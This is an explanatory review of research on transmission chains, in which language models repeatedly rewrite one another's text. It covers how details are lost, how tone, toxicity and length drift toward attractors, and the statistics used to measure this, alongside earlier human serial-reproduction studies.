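# Drift toward attractors in transmission chains of language models

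## Transmission chains, from human memory experiments to language models

A transmission chain is a series of agents in which each one receives only the previous agent's text and passes on its own version, as in the children's game of telephone. Psychologists have used such chains since the 1930s to study how stories change in the retelling, and since about 2023 researchers have run the same experiment with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their interest is partly practical, because one model may condense a news report, another rewrite it and a third adapt it for a new audience, while the person at the end reads only the last version. If every model shifts the text a little in the same direction, the result may reflect the models more than the original. A larger worry is that a long chain might turn a bias that is weak in each agent into a strong bias of the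 whole chain.

### One chain, step by step

*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) started from an invented 195-word news item. In the story, the Riverside City Council votes 6–3 to spend $4.7 million renovating three public libraries. The library director calls the plan a turning point for public education. A councilman who voted against it thinks the budget will probably increase, citing a 2019 parks project that ran 40% over budget. In a survey, 62% of respondents support the plan.

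A language model received this item with an instruction. After a line presenting the text as information from an AI agent, the instruction was "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent." The model wrote a message, a second agent received that message with the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. In each step, one agent read and rewrote the text. The researchers ran the chain 100 times. On average, 8.8 of the 26 details they tracked remained in the final text, which was about 50 words long.

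Agent 40 receives only the instruction and the message from agent 39, not the news item, any of the earlier messages, or a count of the steps so far. If an early agent writes that the budget "will" increase, no later agent can find out that the councilman only called this likely. A survey figure that is dropped at step 3 can return only by luck or invention. Ghafouri and Ferrara checked this by asking the model to rewrite the last message for a human reader, and the average count of surviving details rose from 8.7 to 8.8.

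A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and calculates how probable each possible next word is. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In a chain, the prompt consists of the instruction and the incoming message. An agent here is a single fresh call to the model, which retains nothing from other calls. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it, or train it further, to follow instructions and avoid, for example, abusive language. Either stage can give the model a leaning, a tendency to shift content in one direction.

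Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely word, and a chain can get stuck repeating itself. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, rephrase the sentence "We begin with a prologue" and then repeatedly rephrase its own output. The model kept alternating between "begin" and "start". At higher temperatures, chains take longer to repeat themselves and produce many more distinct sentences.

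Geng and colleagues also define a step formally. For a fixed model, instruction and temperature, the text s has a probability P(s′ | s) of producing the text s′. Together, these probabilities form the one-step rule. The process is a Markov chain because the next text depends only on the present one. A step may contain several calls. For a translation into another language and back, P(s′ | s) is the sum, over all possible foreign versions, of the probability of each version times the probability that it translates back into s′. If the rule stays the same throughout, it determines the probability of everything a long chain can do, though a single output is not enough to work out those probabilities.

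Translation chains clearly show the effect of giving a model no access to earlier versions of a text. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had the small model Llama-3.1-8B translate news from English into Thai and back 100 times, with instructions to preserve all the original meaning. One item began as a report that a lorry driver had been fined after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. By round 10, a bus had been fined $50,000 because a large rock had come loose from it. By round 100, a small car was receiving $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion. The model at round 11 may have translated its input quite well, but that input was already about a bus. Thai was the worst of the six languages in the study, and chains through French lost far less.

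### Stories and risks in human chains

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the transmission chain method, which he called serial reproduction, in his book *Remembering* (1932). One person read a short text and later wrote it down from memory, the next person did the same with that version, and so on. In his best-known case, British participants passed on a Native American story and gradually altered it to fit their cultural expectations. Bartlett concluded that people rebuild a story from what they already find plausible.

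*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) shows more exactly how that can happen. The researchers ran 15 chains and analyzed up to ten people in each. The first participant spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, and then discussed it with a second participant. The second discussed it with a third, and so on, and none of the later participants read the articles. The researchers recorded the conversations and separately coded which of 61 pieces of information came up and whether each sentence made triclosan sound dangerous or safe.

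Information was lost and distorted along the chains. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 items, of which 13 reached the second position and only 3, all distorted, reached the last. Different chains also kept different items. One ended up focused on breast-feeding, another on Greenpeace protests. On average, 53% of the items in one chain were missing from another at the first position, and 87% at the tenth.

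Both alarming and reassuring statements were lost along the chain, but the reassuring ones disappeared faster. In the researchers' fitted curves, about 24% of the alarming statements and 11% of the reassuring ones remained at position ten. Speakers tended to slant the message toward their own opinion, and listeners then shifted their opinion toward the message. People who thought triclosan was more dangerous favored alarming statements over reassuring ones more strongly, but the correlation was only 0.25, and some participants slanted the message away from their own opinion.

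Moussaïd and colleagues put this loop into a simulation. Each simulated listener's view moves toward the message by a fraction s of the gap between them, and the experiment suggested an s of about 0.45. Each speaker then adds or drops statements at random, with odds that depend on the speaker's view. In a chain of like-minded people, a neutral message soon came to express the view they had all started with, and after that it no longer changed anyone's mind. But a neutral message in a neutral group could also end at either extreme, because small random changes compounded. A single chain that ends at an extreme is therefore poor evidence of a leaning, and it takes many chains to distinguish drift, which is change that accumulates in one direction, from random wandering.

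The stronger claims about amplification come from this simulation, not from the participants. In the experiment, the alarming share of the message rose, but behavior varied too much within and between chains for the researchers to study the process systematically, and the chains were short, at ten people each.

### Why retold stories settle down

After the first two positions in the chain, each piece of information had about a one-in-five chance of being lost at every handover. At that rate, about one item in ninety would survive twenty handovers. This makes it puzzling that folk tales and recipes stay recognizable over far more retellings.

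The anthropologist Dan Sperber argued in the 1980s that ideas can stay stable without faithful copying, provided that people's errors lead toward the same form. This view is now known as cultural attraction theory. Suppose that tellers of a tale find three trials for the hero more natural than two or four. Someone who hears four may pass on three, someone who hears two may add one, and someone who hears three will probably leave the number alone. The tale keeps its three trials for centuries, even if every teller is careless, because their errors lead back to three. The form toward which errors lead is called an attractor.

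Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, took this theory over for language models. They quote the philosopher Andrew Buskell, for whom attractors are a theorist's way of capturing the fact that retelling produces some variants more readily than others. On that reading an attractor is a summary of where changes tend to lead, and it leaves open why they lead there. For people the reasons may lie in memory, in habit or in what a culture finds sensible. (A neighboring theory, iterated learning, traces them to the assumptions that learners bring to what they hear.)

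Chains can test the theory's prediction that versions that start far apart should end up close together. Results from the triclosan study suggest testing each property separately, since its chains grew less alike in their facts while the overall balance of tone moved toward alarm.

### Models in place of people

Participants in Bartlett's experiment had to reconstruct the story from memory, whereas a language model writes its version with the whole incoming text still in the prompt. Ordinary forgetting therefore cannot explain why the survey figure disappears from the library story. The listeners in the triclosan study came away with changed opinions, but a model carries nothing from one step to the next except the text.

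Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) ran early chains with ChatGPT in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*. They wrote that human biases can arise in attention, in memory or in passing something on, whereas a model's bias can only come from its training material. That is a fair account of where a model's leanings originate, if training material includes whatever developers use for fine-tuning. However, the leanings that show up in a given chain also depend on the instruction.

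In a 15-agent rumor chain in *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (2024), models relayed a message more accurately than people do, and tended to lengthen it where people shorten it. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reran such a chain, also with 15 agents, without the directive to be accurate, and the meaning drifted significantly faster. It treats the earlier accuracy as an artifact of prompting. That seems only half right, because every chain of models runs on some instruction, so there is no neutral condition that shows what models "naturally" do to a text. Length also depends on the instruction. A model that has to share "the important parts" will cut, as when the library story shrank to a quarter of its size, while a model that has to paraphrase may well elaborate.

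Model chains also tend to have less varied members than human chains. The triclosan chains mixed people who exaggerated the danger with people who played it down, and such differences partly cancel. In most model chains, every agent is the same model with the same instruction. Their outputs still vary by chance, but no agent has an opposite bias to offset the one they share. This comes close to the like-minded chains in the simulation by Moussaïd and colleagues, where amplification was strongest. Researchers can vary this design by mixing models or instructions.

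Finally, model chains are easy to repeat. The triclosan study needed about 150 people for its 15 chains. Perez and colleagues combined six models, three instructions and 20 starting texts, and ran each combination five times for 50 steps, for a total of 1,800 chains and 90,000 rewritings. Ghafouri and Ferrara ran 1,000 chains of 100 steps for just one of their questions. At this scale, an experimenter can start from deliberately different texts, repeat each start many times and separate drift from wandering, which is hard to do with 15 human chains.

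### Retraining, conversation and debate

Transmission chains differ from model collapse, the decline that can occur when developers train each new model on the output of the last one. In model collapse, rare kinds of content disappear over the generations and the most probable kinds take over. In a transmission chain, the model stays frozen and only the text changes, so any degradation doesn't carry over to a new chain started from the original text. The symptoms can still look similar. Perez and colleagues found that in some chains where Mistral-7B was instructed to continue a text, it filled very long outputs with hashtagged keywords, which reminded them of model collapse. They removed the keywords before their main analysis and reported them separately.

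Conversations differ from transmission chains in what each agent receives. When two chatbots talk, each normally writes its next turn with the earlier turns still in the prompt, including the opening message. It can therefore recover a detail that later turns dropped, and it sees every repetition of a recurring phrase. Perez and colleagues call their chains "multi-turn" interactions, a term that elsewhere usually means conversation, but their agents receive only the latest text.

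In a voting or debating group, several agents work on the same question and then pool or criticize their answers. Mohamed and colleagues note that such exchanges often improve accuracy on mathematical and logical tasks. They help because an agent that sees several answers can compare them, and because mistakes that agents make independently tend to cancel in a vote. An agent in a chain receives only one version and has nothing to compare it with. Voting gives much less protection against a bias that all the agents share, because a majority of identical copies will usually lean the same way.

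## What counts as an attractor, and how one is measured

If every agent in a chain has the same bias, the final text should depend mostly on that bias and very little on the starting text. A few final messages aren't enough to show whether this happens. A chain may end up repeating one sentence, alternating between two, or producing new sentences whose tone no longer changes. Researchers have used the word "attractor" for all three, but each requires different evidence.

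### Fixed points, cycles and basins

The simplest case is temperature zero, which most papers call greedy decoding. The model then gives exactly one output for each text, so each step applies a function f, and the chain runs s, f(s), f(f(s)) and so on. If outputs have a maximum length, only finitely many texts are possible, so a long enough chain must produce some text twice. Since the next text depends only on the present one, whatever followed the first appearance also follows the second. Every greedy chain therefore ends in a loop, at least on hardware that computes the same result each time.

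A loop of length one is a fixed point, a text that the model returns unchanged. A longer loop is a cycle. Texts that the chain passes through before it enters a loop are transient. The basin of a loop is the set of starting texts that lead into it.

The alternation between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue" is a cycle of length two. When Geng and colleagues gave the same sentence and instruction to Llama-3.1-8B, the chain alternated instead between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue". The original sentence is transient in this chain, because neither sentence in the cycle leads back to it. The researchers ran 50-step chains with four models, starting with 450 opening sentences from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. With greedy decoding, the chains typically fell into a fixed point or a short cycle after a few steps.

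A loop doesn't show that the text has become good. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had two small models repeatedly look for and fix bugs in C++ programs, with only the current code as input at each step. Some greedy chains added and removed the same changes forever. Some of these cycles alternated between a program that passed every test and one that failed. Other chains stopped changing because the model tried to replace a passage that wasn't in the file, so the edit had no effect and the same file went in again. Cycles were much more common when the instruction allowed one fix at a time than when the model rewrote the whole file.

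These loops are also rather weak attractors. Rephrasing a text means keeping its meaning, so a chain about a prologue will not converge with a chain about a council vote. The basin of each loop may contain little more than paraphrases of one sentence. The concern about drift is that texts that differ a lot in tone, length or viewpoint may end up close together, and a cycle in the wording of one chain is not evidence of that.

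### What randomness changes

Above temperature zero, a chain can leave a loop it has entered. What may settle down instead is the probability of finding it at each text. A long-run distribution π is a set of such probabilities that a further step leaves unchanged:

π(s′) = Σₛ π(s) P(s′ | s)

Individual texts may go on changing at every step, as long as the changes balance.

The bug-fixing chains give a small example if each program is classed only as correct or incorrect. Wang-Lin and colleagues started with correct programs and had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at temperature 0.7, make one fix at a time. A step broke a correct program 21.6% of the time and repaired an incorrect one 2.0% of the time. At those rates, a set of all-correct programs falls to 78.4% correct after one step and about 62% after two. Breakage and repair balance when 0.216 × c = 0.020 × (1 − c), where c is the share of correct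 programs, which gives c ≈ 8.5%.

That calculation wrongly assumes that the next step depends only on whether the current program is correct. In otherwise identical chains that started from incorrect programs, the repair rate was 0.7%, which would put the balance at 3.6%. Presumably a program that the model has just broken is easier to repair than one that never worked. Ghafouri and Ferrara treat the text as a chain's only memory, and a score computed from the text omits part of that memory. Most measurements of attractors use scores, and a sequence of scores usually isn't a Markov process, even though the sequence of texts is.

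How far a rephrasing chain drifts under random sampling depends on the model. When Geng and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.7, Llama's version of the five-word prologue sentence grew to 36 words by step 50, adding a "solid foundation" and "essential background information". At the same temperature, Qwen2.5-7B was still switching between "begin" and "start".

Fifty steps may simply be too few, so they extended the chains of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to 500:

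| Source of starting sentences | Distinct sentences in 50 steps (mean) | Distinct sentences in 500 steps (mean) | Chains with a new sentence in the last 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film scripts | 24.1 | 104.2 | 67.3% |
| Book summaries | 24.2 | 105.6 | 66.0% |
| News | 30.7 | 162.8 | 76.0% |

New sentences become rarer but don't stop appearing. There are 24–31 in the first fifty steps and an average of roughly 9–15 in each later fifty. Geng and colleagues also fitted a one-step rule to the sentences that each chain visited at least five times, usually about ten. By that estimate, the chains would spend 62–74% of their time on these sentences in the long run. But the fitted long-run distribution predicted the second half of a chain no better than sentence counts from the first half did, and the researchers concluded that the chains had not settled even after 500 steps.

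The result also depends on the unit of text. When whole paragraphs were rephrased for 50 steps, they rarely repeated exactly, but single sentences within them kept recurring. For example, "Suddenly, the ghost appears" occurred 41 times in one run.

Randomness also blurs the boundaries between basins, because the same starting text can lead to different end-states. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, grouped the end-states of 30-step loops into clusters and found that two undisturbed runs of the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. Those loops kept their earlier text, so they were not transmission chains, but two chains that end in different clusters may likewise have started from the same text.

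### A cycle that survives some randomness

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds and found that each version tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. For example, a sentence about the filibuster went from "serves as a safeguard" to "acts as a protection" and back.

They measured this with the edit distance d, which counts the character changes needed to turn one text into another, scaled to run from 0 for identical texts to 1. Their periodicity score is

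τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

where Tᵢ is the text after round i. The score was 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A perfect two-step cycle would score 1, but so would a fixed point, so the score alone cannot establish a cycle. The better evidence is their grid of distances between all pairs of rounds. It has a checkerboard pattern, with even-numbered versions close to one another and further from the odd-numbered ones.

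Their explanation is that paraphrasing can be reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, so when a model has to change B, A is often the most likely output. Other reversible tasks should then show the same cycle, and they did. Polishing, clarifying, making informal text formal, and translating back and forth scored between 0.65 and 0.87. When the researchers also showed the model the previous version and required something different from both, the cycle lengthened to three steps. The longer cycle is quite good evidence for the explanation, because it follows from reversibility and is hard to derive from a vague claim that models are repetitive.

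The cycle also persisted when each round used a prompt picked at random from four, when the rounds alternated between four models, and when the temperature was higher. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after every round barely lowered the score, from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62.

This finding is compatible with chains that still produce new sentences after 450 steps, partly because the two studies count different things. Geng and colleagues required an exact repeat, whereas two versions can differ by a few words and still score high on τ. The procedures also differ. Wang and colleagues generated ten candidates in each round and passed on the one that the model rated most probable, which removes much of the randomness of sampling. When they passed on a random candidate instead, periodicity fell. The tendency to return to familiar wording therefore looks robust,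 but a chain with ordinary sampling need not end up repeating the same sentences exactly.

### Instructions that gather and instructions that scatter

Paraphrasing chains may be unusually likely to settle. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) compared one with a chain whose instruction was meant to prevent settling. Both ran for 50 steps on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at temperature 0.8, starting from "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations". The paraphrasing instruction was to write a slightly more natural sentence with exactly the same meaning. The other was to summarize the text and then negate its main idea "completely in an abstract way".

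Tacheny compared meanings using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Tacheny then converted each comparison into a similarity score calibrated on human judgments. In the rewriting chain, neighboring versions scored 0.82 to 0.95, and similarity to the original sentence leveled off near 0.75. In the negation chain, neighboring versions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the original was mostly below 0.2.

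Tacheny calls the first regime contractive and the second exploratory, and concludes that the instruction controls which one occurs. The contrast is large enough to show that an instruction can change the regime. But Tacheny tested only one model, so the choice of model may also matter.

In this study, an attractor is the center of a cluster, which is a stretch of one chain where successive texts stay similar. A claim about drift needs a much stronger definition. The experiment used only one starting sentence, so it can't show whether different starts converge. The number of attractors also depends on how tight a cluster has to be. The same rewriting chain had five clusters at the strictest setting, two at the middle one and one at the loosest. Even within a cluster, the content can change. By step 50, the text described music as fostering connections "across cultures and time zones" and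 no longer mentioned generations.

Tacheny describes the negation chain's exploratory regime as unbounded, but the embeddings all lie on a sphere, so the chain cannot move arbitrarily far. He found no cluster at the thresholds he used, which rules out convergence in meaning at those thresholds but not convergence in other properties. The texts' average length or tone can hold steady even while their meaning changes sharply at every step.

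Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, define an attractor in conversations more strictly, as a stable set of behaviors that does not depend on the topic. Perez and colleagues apply the corresponding idea to transmission chains by starting from deliberately different texts and measuring how much of the difference remains at the end.

### Estimating an attractor from first and last values

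Their method works on one property at a time. For a given model and instruction, each of their 100 chains gives one point on a graph, with the property's value in the starting text on the horizontal axis and its value after 50 steps on the vertical axis. They fit a straight line through the points:

final value = I + s × initial value

The intercept I is the predicted final value for a chain that starts at zero. The slope s is the fraction of an initial difference that remains at the end of the chain. If two starting texts differ by 0.5 in toxicity and s is 0.2, the predicted difference at the end is 0.1.

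Now suppose that another 50 steps would act on the text in the same way. The output of the first block becomes the input of the second, so the line can be used again on its own result. A value l that comes out of this unchanged must satisfy l = I + s × l, and therefore

l = I / (1 − s)

This is the attractor position. Subtracting l from both sides of the fitted line gives final value − l = s × (initial value − l), so each block multiplies the distance from l by s. After k blocks,

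value = l + sᵏ × (initial value − l)

If |s| is below 1, the distance shrinks toward zero and the method counts l as an attractor. Its strength is 1 − |s|, or 1 − s when the slope is between 0 and 1.

For example, if toxicity is scored from 0 to 1, with I = 0.08 and s = 0.2, the attractor's position is 0.08 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.1 and its strength is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A text that starts at 0.6 has a predicted toxicity of 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20 after 50 steps, 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.12 after 100, and 0.104 after 150. Its distance from the attractor falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in the first 50 steps and to 0.02 in the next 50. A text that starts at 0 is predicted to rise to 0.08 and then to 0.096, so the same attractor can raise the toxicity of some texts and lower that of others.

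A negative slope such as −0.5 makes the values alternate between the two sides of l as they approach it. A slope above 1 makes them move further and further from l. If s = 1 and I = 0, every value stays the same, so the end depends entirely on the start. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) contains a toy case of this last kind, though it models repeated refitting rather than rewriting. In it, a text of zeros and ones stays forever at whichever digit it begins with, so 0 and 1 are both stable endpoints, but texts that begin differently do not reach a common one.

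The method's advantages are that it uses many different starts, gives a degree of attraction instead of a yes or no, and puts all the properties on a common scale of strength. Perez and colleagues also checked it by estimating positions from the first ten steps and comparing them by eye with the actual values after 50, and they judged the match good. But the measured strength depends on the length of the chain. Attraction will usually look stronger over 50 steps than over ten for the same model and instruction, so strengths from studies with different chain lengths are not directly comparable.

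### Where the line misleads

A low slope means that the final value no longer depends linearly on the initial one, but it doesn't show that the chains converge. An agent that ignores its input and writes texts with random toxicity between 0 and 1 would have a slope of zero, a position of 0.5 and the maximum strength of 1, yet its final values would be scattered over the whole scale. An attractor in the everyday sense also requires the points to lie close to the line, so studies have to report the spread of final values alongside the strength.

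Errors in the initial scores can make a weak attractor look stronger and shift its estimated position toward the middle of the starting texts. Suppose the true slope is 0.8, so that a chain preserves most of the difference between starting texts. If the scoring errors have a quarter of the variance of the true values and are unrelated to them, the expected slope falls to 0.8 × 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.64. Estimated strength then rises from 0.20 to 0.36, although the chains behave the same. If the true position is 0.1 and the starting values average 0.5, the true line gives an average final value of 0.42. The flatter line passes through the same average point, so its intercept is 0.10 and the estimated position is about 0.28.

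Running each text five times doesn't correct an error in the initial score, because all five runs share that score. An automatic classifier that always gives the same text the same score can still be wrong. It may overrate the hostility of a harmless comment because of one crude word, which the first paraphrase may drop. The score then falls sharply although the text's actual hostility hasn't changed, and the fall appears as attraction in the regression. Scoring several paraphrases of each starting text, or having people rate them, would show how large this effect is.

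The straight line also allows only one attractor. Suppose there are two, at 0.2 and 0.8, and each text goes to the nearer one. Four chains starting at 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 end at 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. The best-fitting line through these points has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of 0.05, which implies a single weak attractor, of strength 0.1, at 0.5. No chain ends there, because 0.5 is the boundary between the two basins and texts near it move away.

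If each chain reaches one of the two at random, the estimate fails in the opposite direction. Half the chains from every start end at 0.2 and half at 0.8, so the slope is zero and the method gives an attractor of full strength at 0.5. This matters in practice because Perez and colleagues themselves saw the positivity scores of both Llama3 models split into two peaks over the chain. Two peaks could come from either two basins or a random choice between two outcomes, and telling these apart requires checking whether repeated runs from the same text agree.

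Using the line a second time also assumes that all texts with a toxicity of 0.2 are equivalent, whether a person wrote them or a model has already rewritten them 50 times. The repair rates in the bug-fixing study give reason to doubt this, because chains with the same score later developed differently depending on where they had started. Running some chains for 100 steps would test the assumption directly. If it holds, the second 50 steps should follow the same line as the first.

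### Why chains grow alike without having to meet

If two chains follow the same one-step rule, then on average it never becomes easier to tell from the current text which chain it came from. This result doesn't depend on fitting a regression or choosing a particular property to measure.

Let X and Y be the probability distributions of the current text in the two chains. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how different they are:

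D(X ‖ Y) = Σₛ X(s) log [X(s) / Y(s)]

It is the average evidence that a text from the first chain provides for having come from the first chain and not the second. Geng and colleagues prove that one more step under the same rule cannot increase it. Writing XP and YP for the distributions one step later,

D(XP ‖ YP) ≤ D(X ‖ Y)

They use a standard inequality about sums of logarithms, but a more intuitive argument also works. If an observer sees both the current text s and the next text s′, that pair has probability X(s) × P(s′ | s) in the first chain and Y(s) × P(s′ | s) in the second. P(s′ | s) cancels from the ratio of these probabilities, so seeing s′ in addition to s adds no evidence about which chain produced the pair. An observer who sees only s′ has less evidence, or at best the same amount.

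Suppose there are only two possible texts, A and B, and each step switches to the other text with probability 0.1. The first chain starts at A with probability 0.9, and the second with probability 0.1. Their divergence is 1.76 at the start (using natural logarithms), 0.97 after one step and 0.58 after two. Eventually both chains are at A half of the time, so the text no longer gives any information about how the chain started.

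But a divergence that cannot increase may still stay the same. If the model copies every text exactly, the divergence stays at 1.76. It also stays constant if every step switches A to B and B to A, as in the "begin" and "start" cycle, because two chains that are out of phase remain so. And if there are two separate sets of texts that chains cannot leave, a chain in one will never meet a chain in the other, however similar the chains within each set become. Geng and colleagues give two conditions that rule out these cases. First, there must be a single set of texts that chains eventually enter and never leave, within which each text can lead to every other. Second, a chain's possible returns to a text must not all fall on a fixed cycle, such as every second step. They add that neither condition is guaranteed for chains of language models.

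Even when both conditions hold, the common endpoint is a distribution. In the example with A and B, two chains with zero divergence still show different texts half the time. The result also doesn't apply to each property separately. A recipe and a war report may start with the same toxicity score and move apart because the model treats them differently. The texts carry less information about their origin than before, but the toxicity score may now reflect more of what remains.

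In principle, ordinary sampling satisfies the conditions if no words are excluded and texts have a maximum length. A language model gives every possible next word at least a tiny probability, so any text can turn into any other in a single step, and there is exactly one long-run distribution. But many experiments discard the least likely words, which can make some transitions impossible. Geng and colleagues, for example, kept only the most likely words that together made up 90% of the probability. Even when a jump from a council vote to a prologue remains possible, it may be too improbable to occur in any chain anyone runs.

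## Convergence of tone, difficulty and length

To test whether different texts end up alike, Perez and colleagues started with widely varied texts: five scientific abstracts ranging from easy to difficult, five social media comments ranging from polite to abusive, and ten news articles that varied in mood and length. The six models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama3, and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B.

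Each chain used one of three instructions: rephrase the text "without modifying its meaning", "create a new original text by taking inspiration from this text", or "continue this text". Agents also had to output only their new text, so under the "continue" instruction the second agent normally saw the first agent's continuation but not the original.

One of the comments came from a Vietnam veteran, who accused a former friend of lying about him and sneering at his combat record, and called him an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After 50 steps of rephrasing by GPT-3.5, the comment was a civil message ending the friendship, though it still complained of the other person's arrogance and insincerity. Fifty steps of taking inspiration turned it into a homily on authentic relationships, and 50 continuations led to a eulogy with the line "Rest easy, knowing that you are surrounded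 by our love and gratitude."

### How the texts were scored

Perez and colleagues scored every text automatically on four properties:

- **Toxicity** is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a text is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. It comes from Detoxify, a classifier that learned from online comments labeled by people.
- **Positivity** runs from −1 to 1. It comes from VADER, a tool for social media posts that adds up ratings for individual words and applies some rules, for example for negation.
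- **Difficulty** is the Gunning fog index, which is 0.4 times the sum of the average sentence length in words and the percentage of words with three or more syllables. A text with 20 words per sentence and 15% long words scores 14, which roughly means 14 years of schooling.
- **Length** is the number of characters.

These scores are crude. A polite accusation can score low on toxicity, as in the rephrased message to the veteran's former friend. The eulogy is full of words like "hope", "love" and "kindness", so a tool that adds up word ratings will probably rate it as cheerful. VADER also compresses its totals by turning a sum x into x / √(x² + 15), so a sum of 4 becomes 0.72 and a sum of 12 becomes 0.95. A long text with many mildly positive words will therefore score close to the maximum.

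### Where the four properties ended up

Toxicity changed fastest, and the scores soon gathered in a narrow peak near zero. The position of this attractor was nearly the same for all models. For every pair of models, the 95% credible interval for the difference in position (the range that contains the difference with 95% probability under the researchers' statistical model) stayed within 0.008 of zero.

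Positivity depended more on the instruction. When models rephrased, the spread of scores after 50 steps still looked much like the initial one. The looser instructions raised the attractor relative to rephrasing, by 0.11 to 0.47 for "take inspiration" and 0.09 to 0.45 for "continue". The smaller Llama3 model had a lower attractor than every other model except the larger Llama3.

VADER's compression may have exaggerated the gap between the two peaks in the Llama3 models' positivity scores, because it pushes the scores of mildly positive and mildly negative long texts toward opposite ends of the scale. But the other four models' scores, also measured with VADER, had a single peak, so compression alone can't explain the split.

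Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama3, and longer with Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers nevertheless found no reliable differences between the language models in the attractor positions for length or difficulty. This is almost no evidence that the positions are similar, because the intervals extend about 2.8 units to either side of their centers, which is almost exactly what the starting assumptions of the researchers' statistical model would give with no data.

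Each of the 72 combinations of model, instruction and property had an attractor by the regression criterion. On the scale from 0 to 1, attractors for toxicity were stronger than those for positivity or difficulty by about 0.13 to 0.36, and stronger than those for length by 0.24 to 0.47. Attractors were weaker for GPT-4o-mini and the larger Llama3 than for GPT-3.5, the smaller Llama3 and Mixtral-8x7B. GPT-4o-mini and the larger Llama3 were probably the most capable models in the study, so more capable models may keep more of the original text, but six models are too few to establish this.

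### Looser instructions and higher temperatures

The instruction also affected attractor strength. "Continue" produced stronger attractors than "take inspiration", by 0.08 to 0.28, and "take inspiration" produced stronger attractors than "rephrase", by 0.04 to 0.24. Rewording each instruction in five ways made little difference, nor did using 100 starting texts instead of 20. Perez and colleagues ran both checks only on the smaller Llama3.

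The three instructions differ in more than how much freedom they allow, so the researchers ran a further test on the same model. They kept the "take inspiration" instruction and asked for changes that were "very minor", "a few small", "moderate", "notable" or "radical". Attractors became stronger as the permitted changes grew, except the attractor for length. The researchers attribute this exception to "radical" describing a change in a text's meaning, which leaves its length as free as before.

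Part of this effect is built into the measure, because an agent that may change more will usually keep less of the starting text. The new content was also more positive under both looser instructions, which is less obviously a result of the freedom to change more. This shift is better evidence of the models' own tendencies than the higher strength is.

A higher temperature had a similar effect in the smaller Llama3, strengthening the attractors for rephrasing and taking inspiration but not for continuing. Perez and colleagues suggest that randomness makes a restrictive instruction less constraining but adds little when the instruction is already open-ended. Stronger attractors at higher temperatures are compatible with Geng and colleagues' finding that random sampling delays exact repetition, since tone can settle while the wording keeps changing. Extra randomness could also raise the measured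 strength of an attractor without making the texts more similar.

### What the first step doesn't show

Developers mostly evaluate a model on single outputs, so Perez and colleagues asked whether the texts after one step already had the properties of later ones. For each model, instruction and property, they used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the 100 scores after step 1 with the 100 scores after each later step. The test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large.

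In most cases, this probability fell toward zero along the chain, more often under the looser instructions than under rephrasing. Difficulty, for example, could change little at the first step and then change dramatically. The exact probabilities deserve some caution because the 100 chains came from only 20 texts and so were not independent. The probabilities also don't measure the size of a change. But the trend is good evidence that texts keep changing after the first step. The same small shift at every step could produce this trend, without any new bias appearing later.

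In the most striking example, which used a single starting text and the "take inspiration" instruction, Mistral-7B's versions were less toxic after one step than those of the smaller Llama3. After nine steps, Llama3's versions were much less toxic than Mistral-7B's. Someone who chose the less toxic model for a long chain by testing one output would therefore have ended up with the more toxic one.

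This example, though, comes from only one of 20 texts, with five chains per model. Across all the texts, these two models' estimated toxicity attractors are less than 0.01 apart. The example shows that a one-step ranking can reverse, but not how often this happens.

### Where the attractors come from

Perez and colleagues also compared two models, Mixtral-8x7B and the larger Llama3, with their base versions, which had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions. Fine-tuning lowered the attractor position for length, raised it for difficulty, and left it roughly unchanged for toxicity and positivity. It also strengthened the toxicity attractor and weakened the difficulty attractor.

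The researchers suggest that the base models already produced inoffensive text because developers had filtered their training data. They also suggest that fine-tuning strengthens attraction where people's preferences are strong and uniform, as they are about abuse, and weakens it where preferences vary. This is plausible, but two pairs of models are too few to establish it. Base models are also bad at following instructions. When asked to rephrase a text, a base model may just continue the document instead. Some of the difference may therefore come from whether the model did the task at all.

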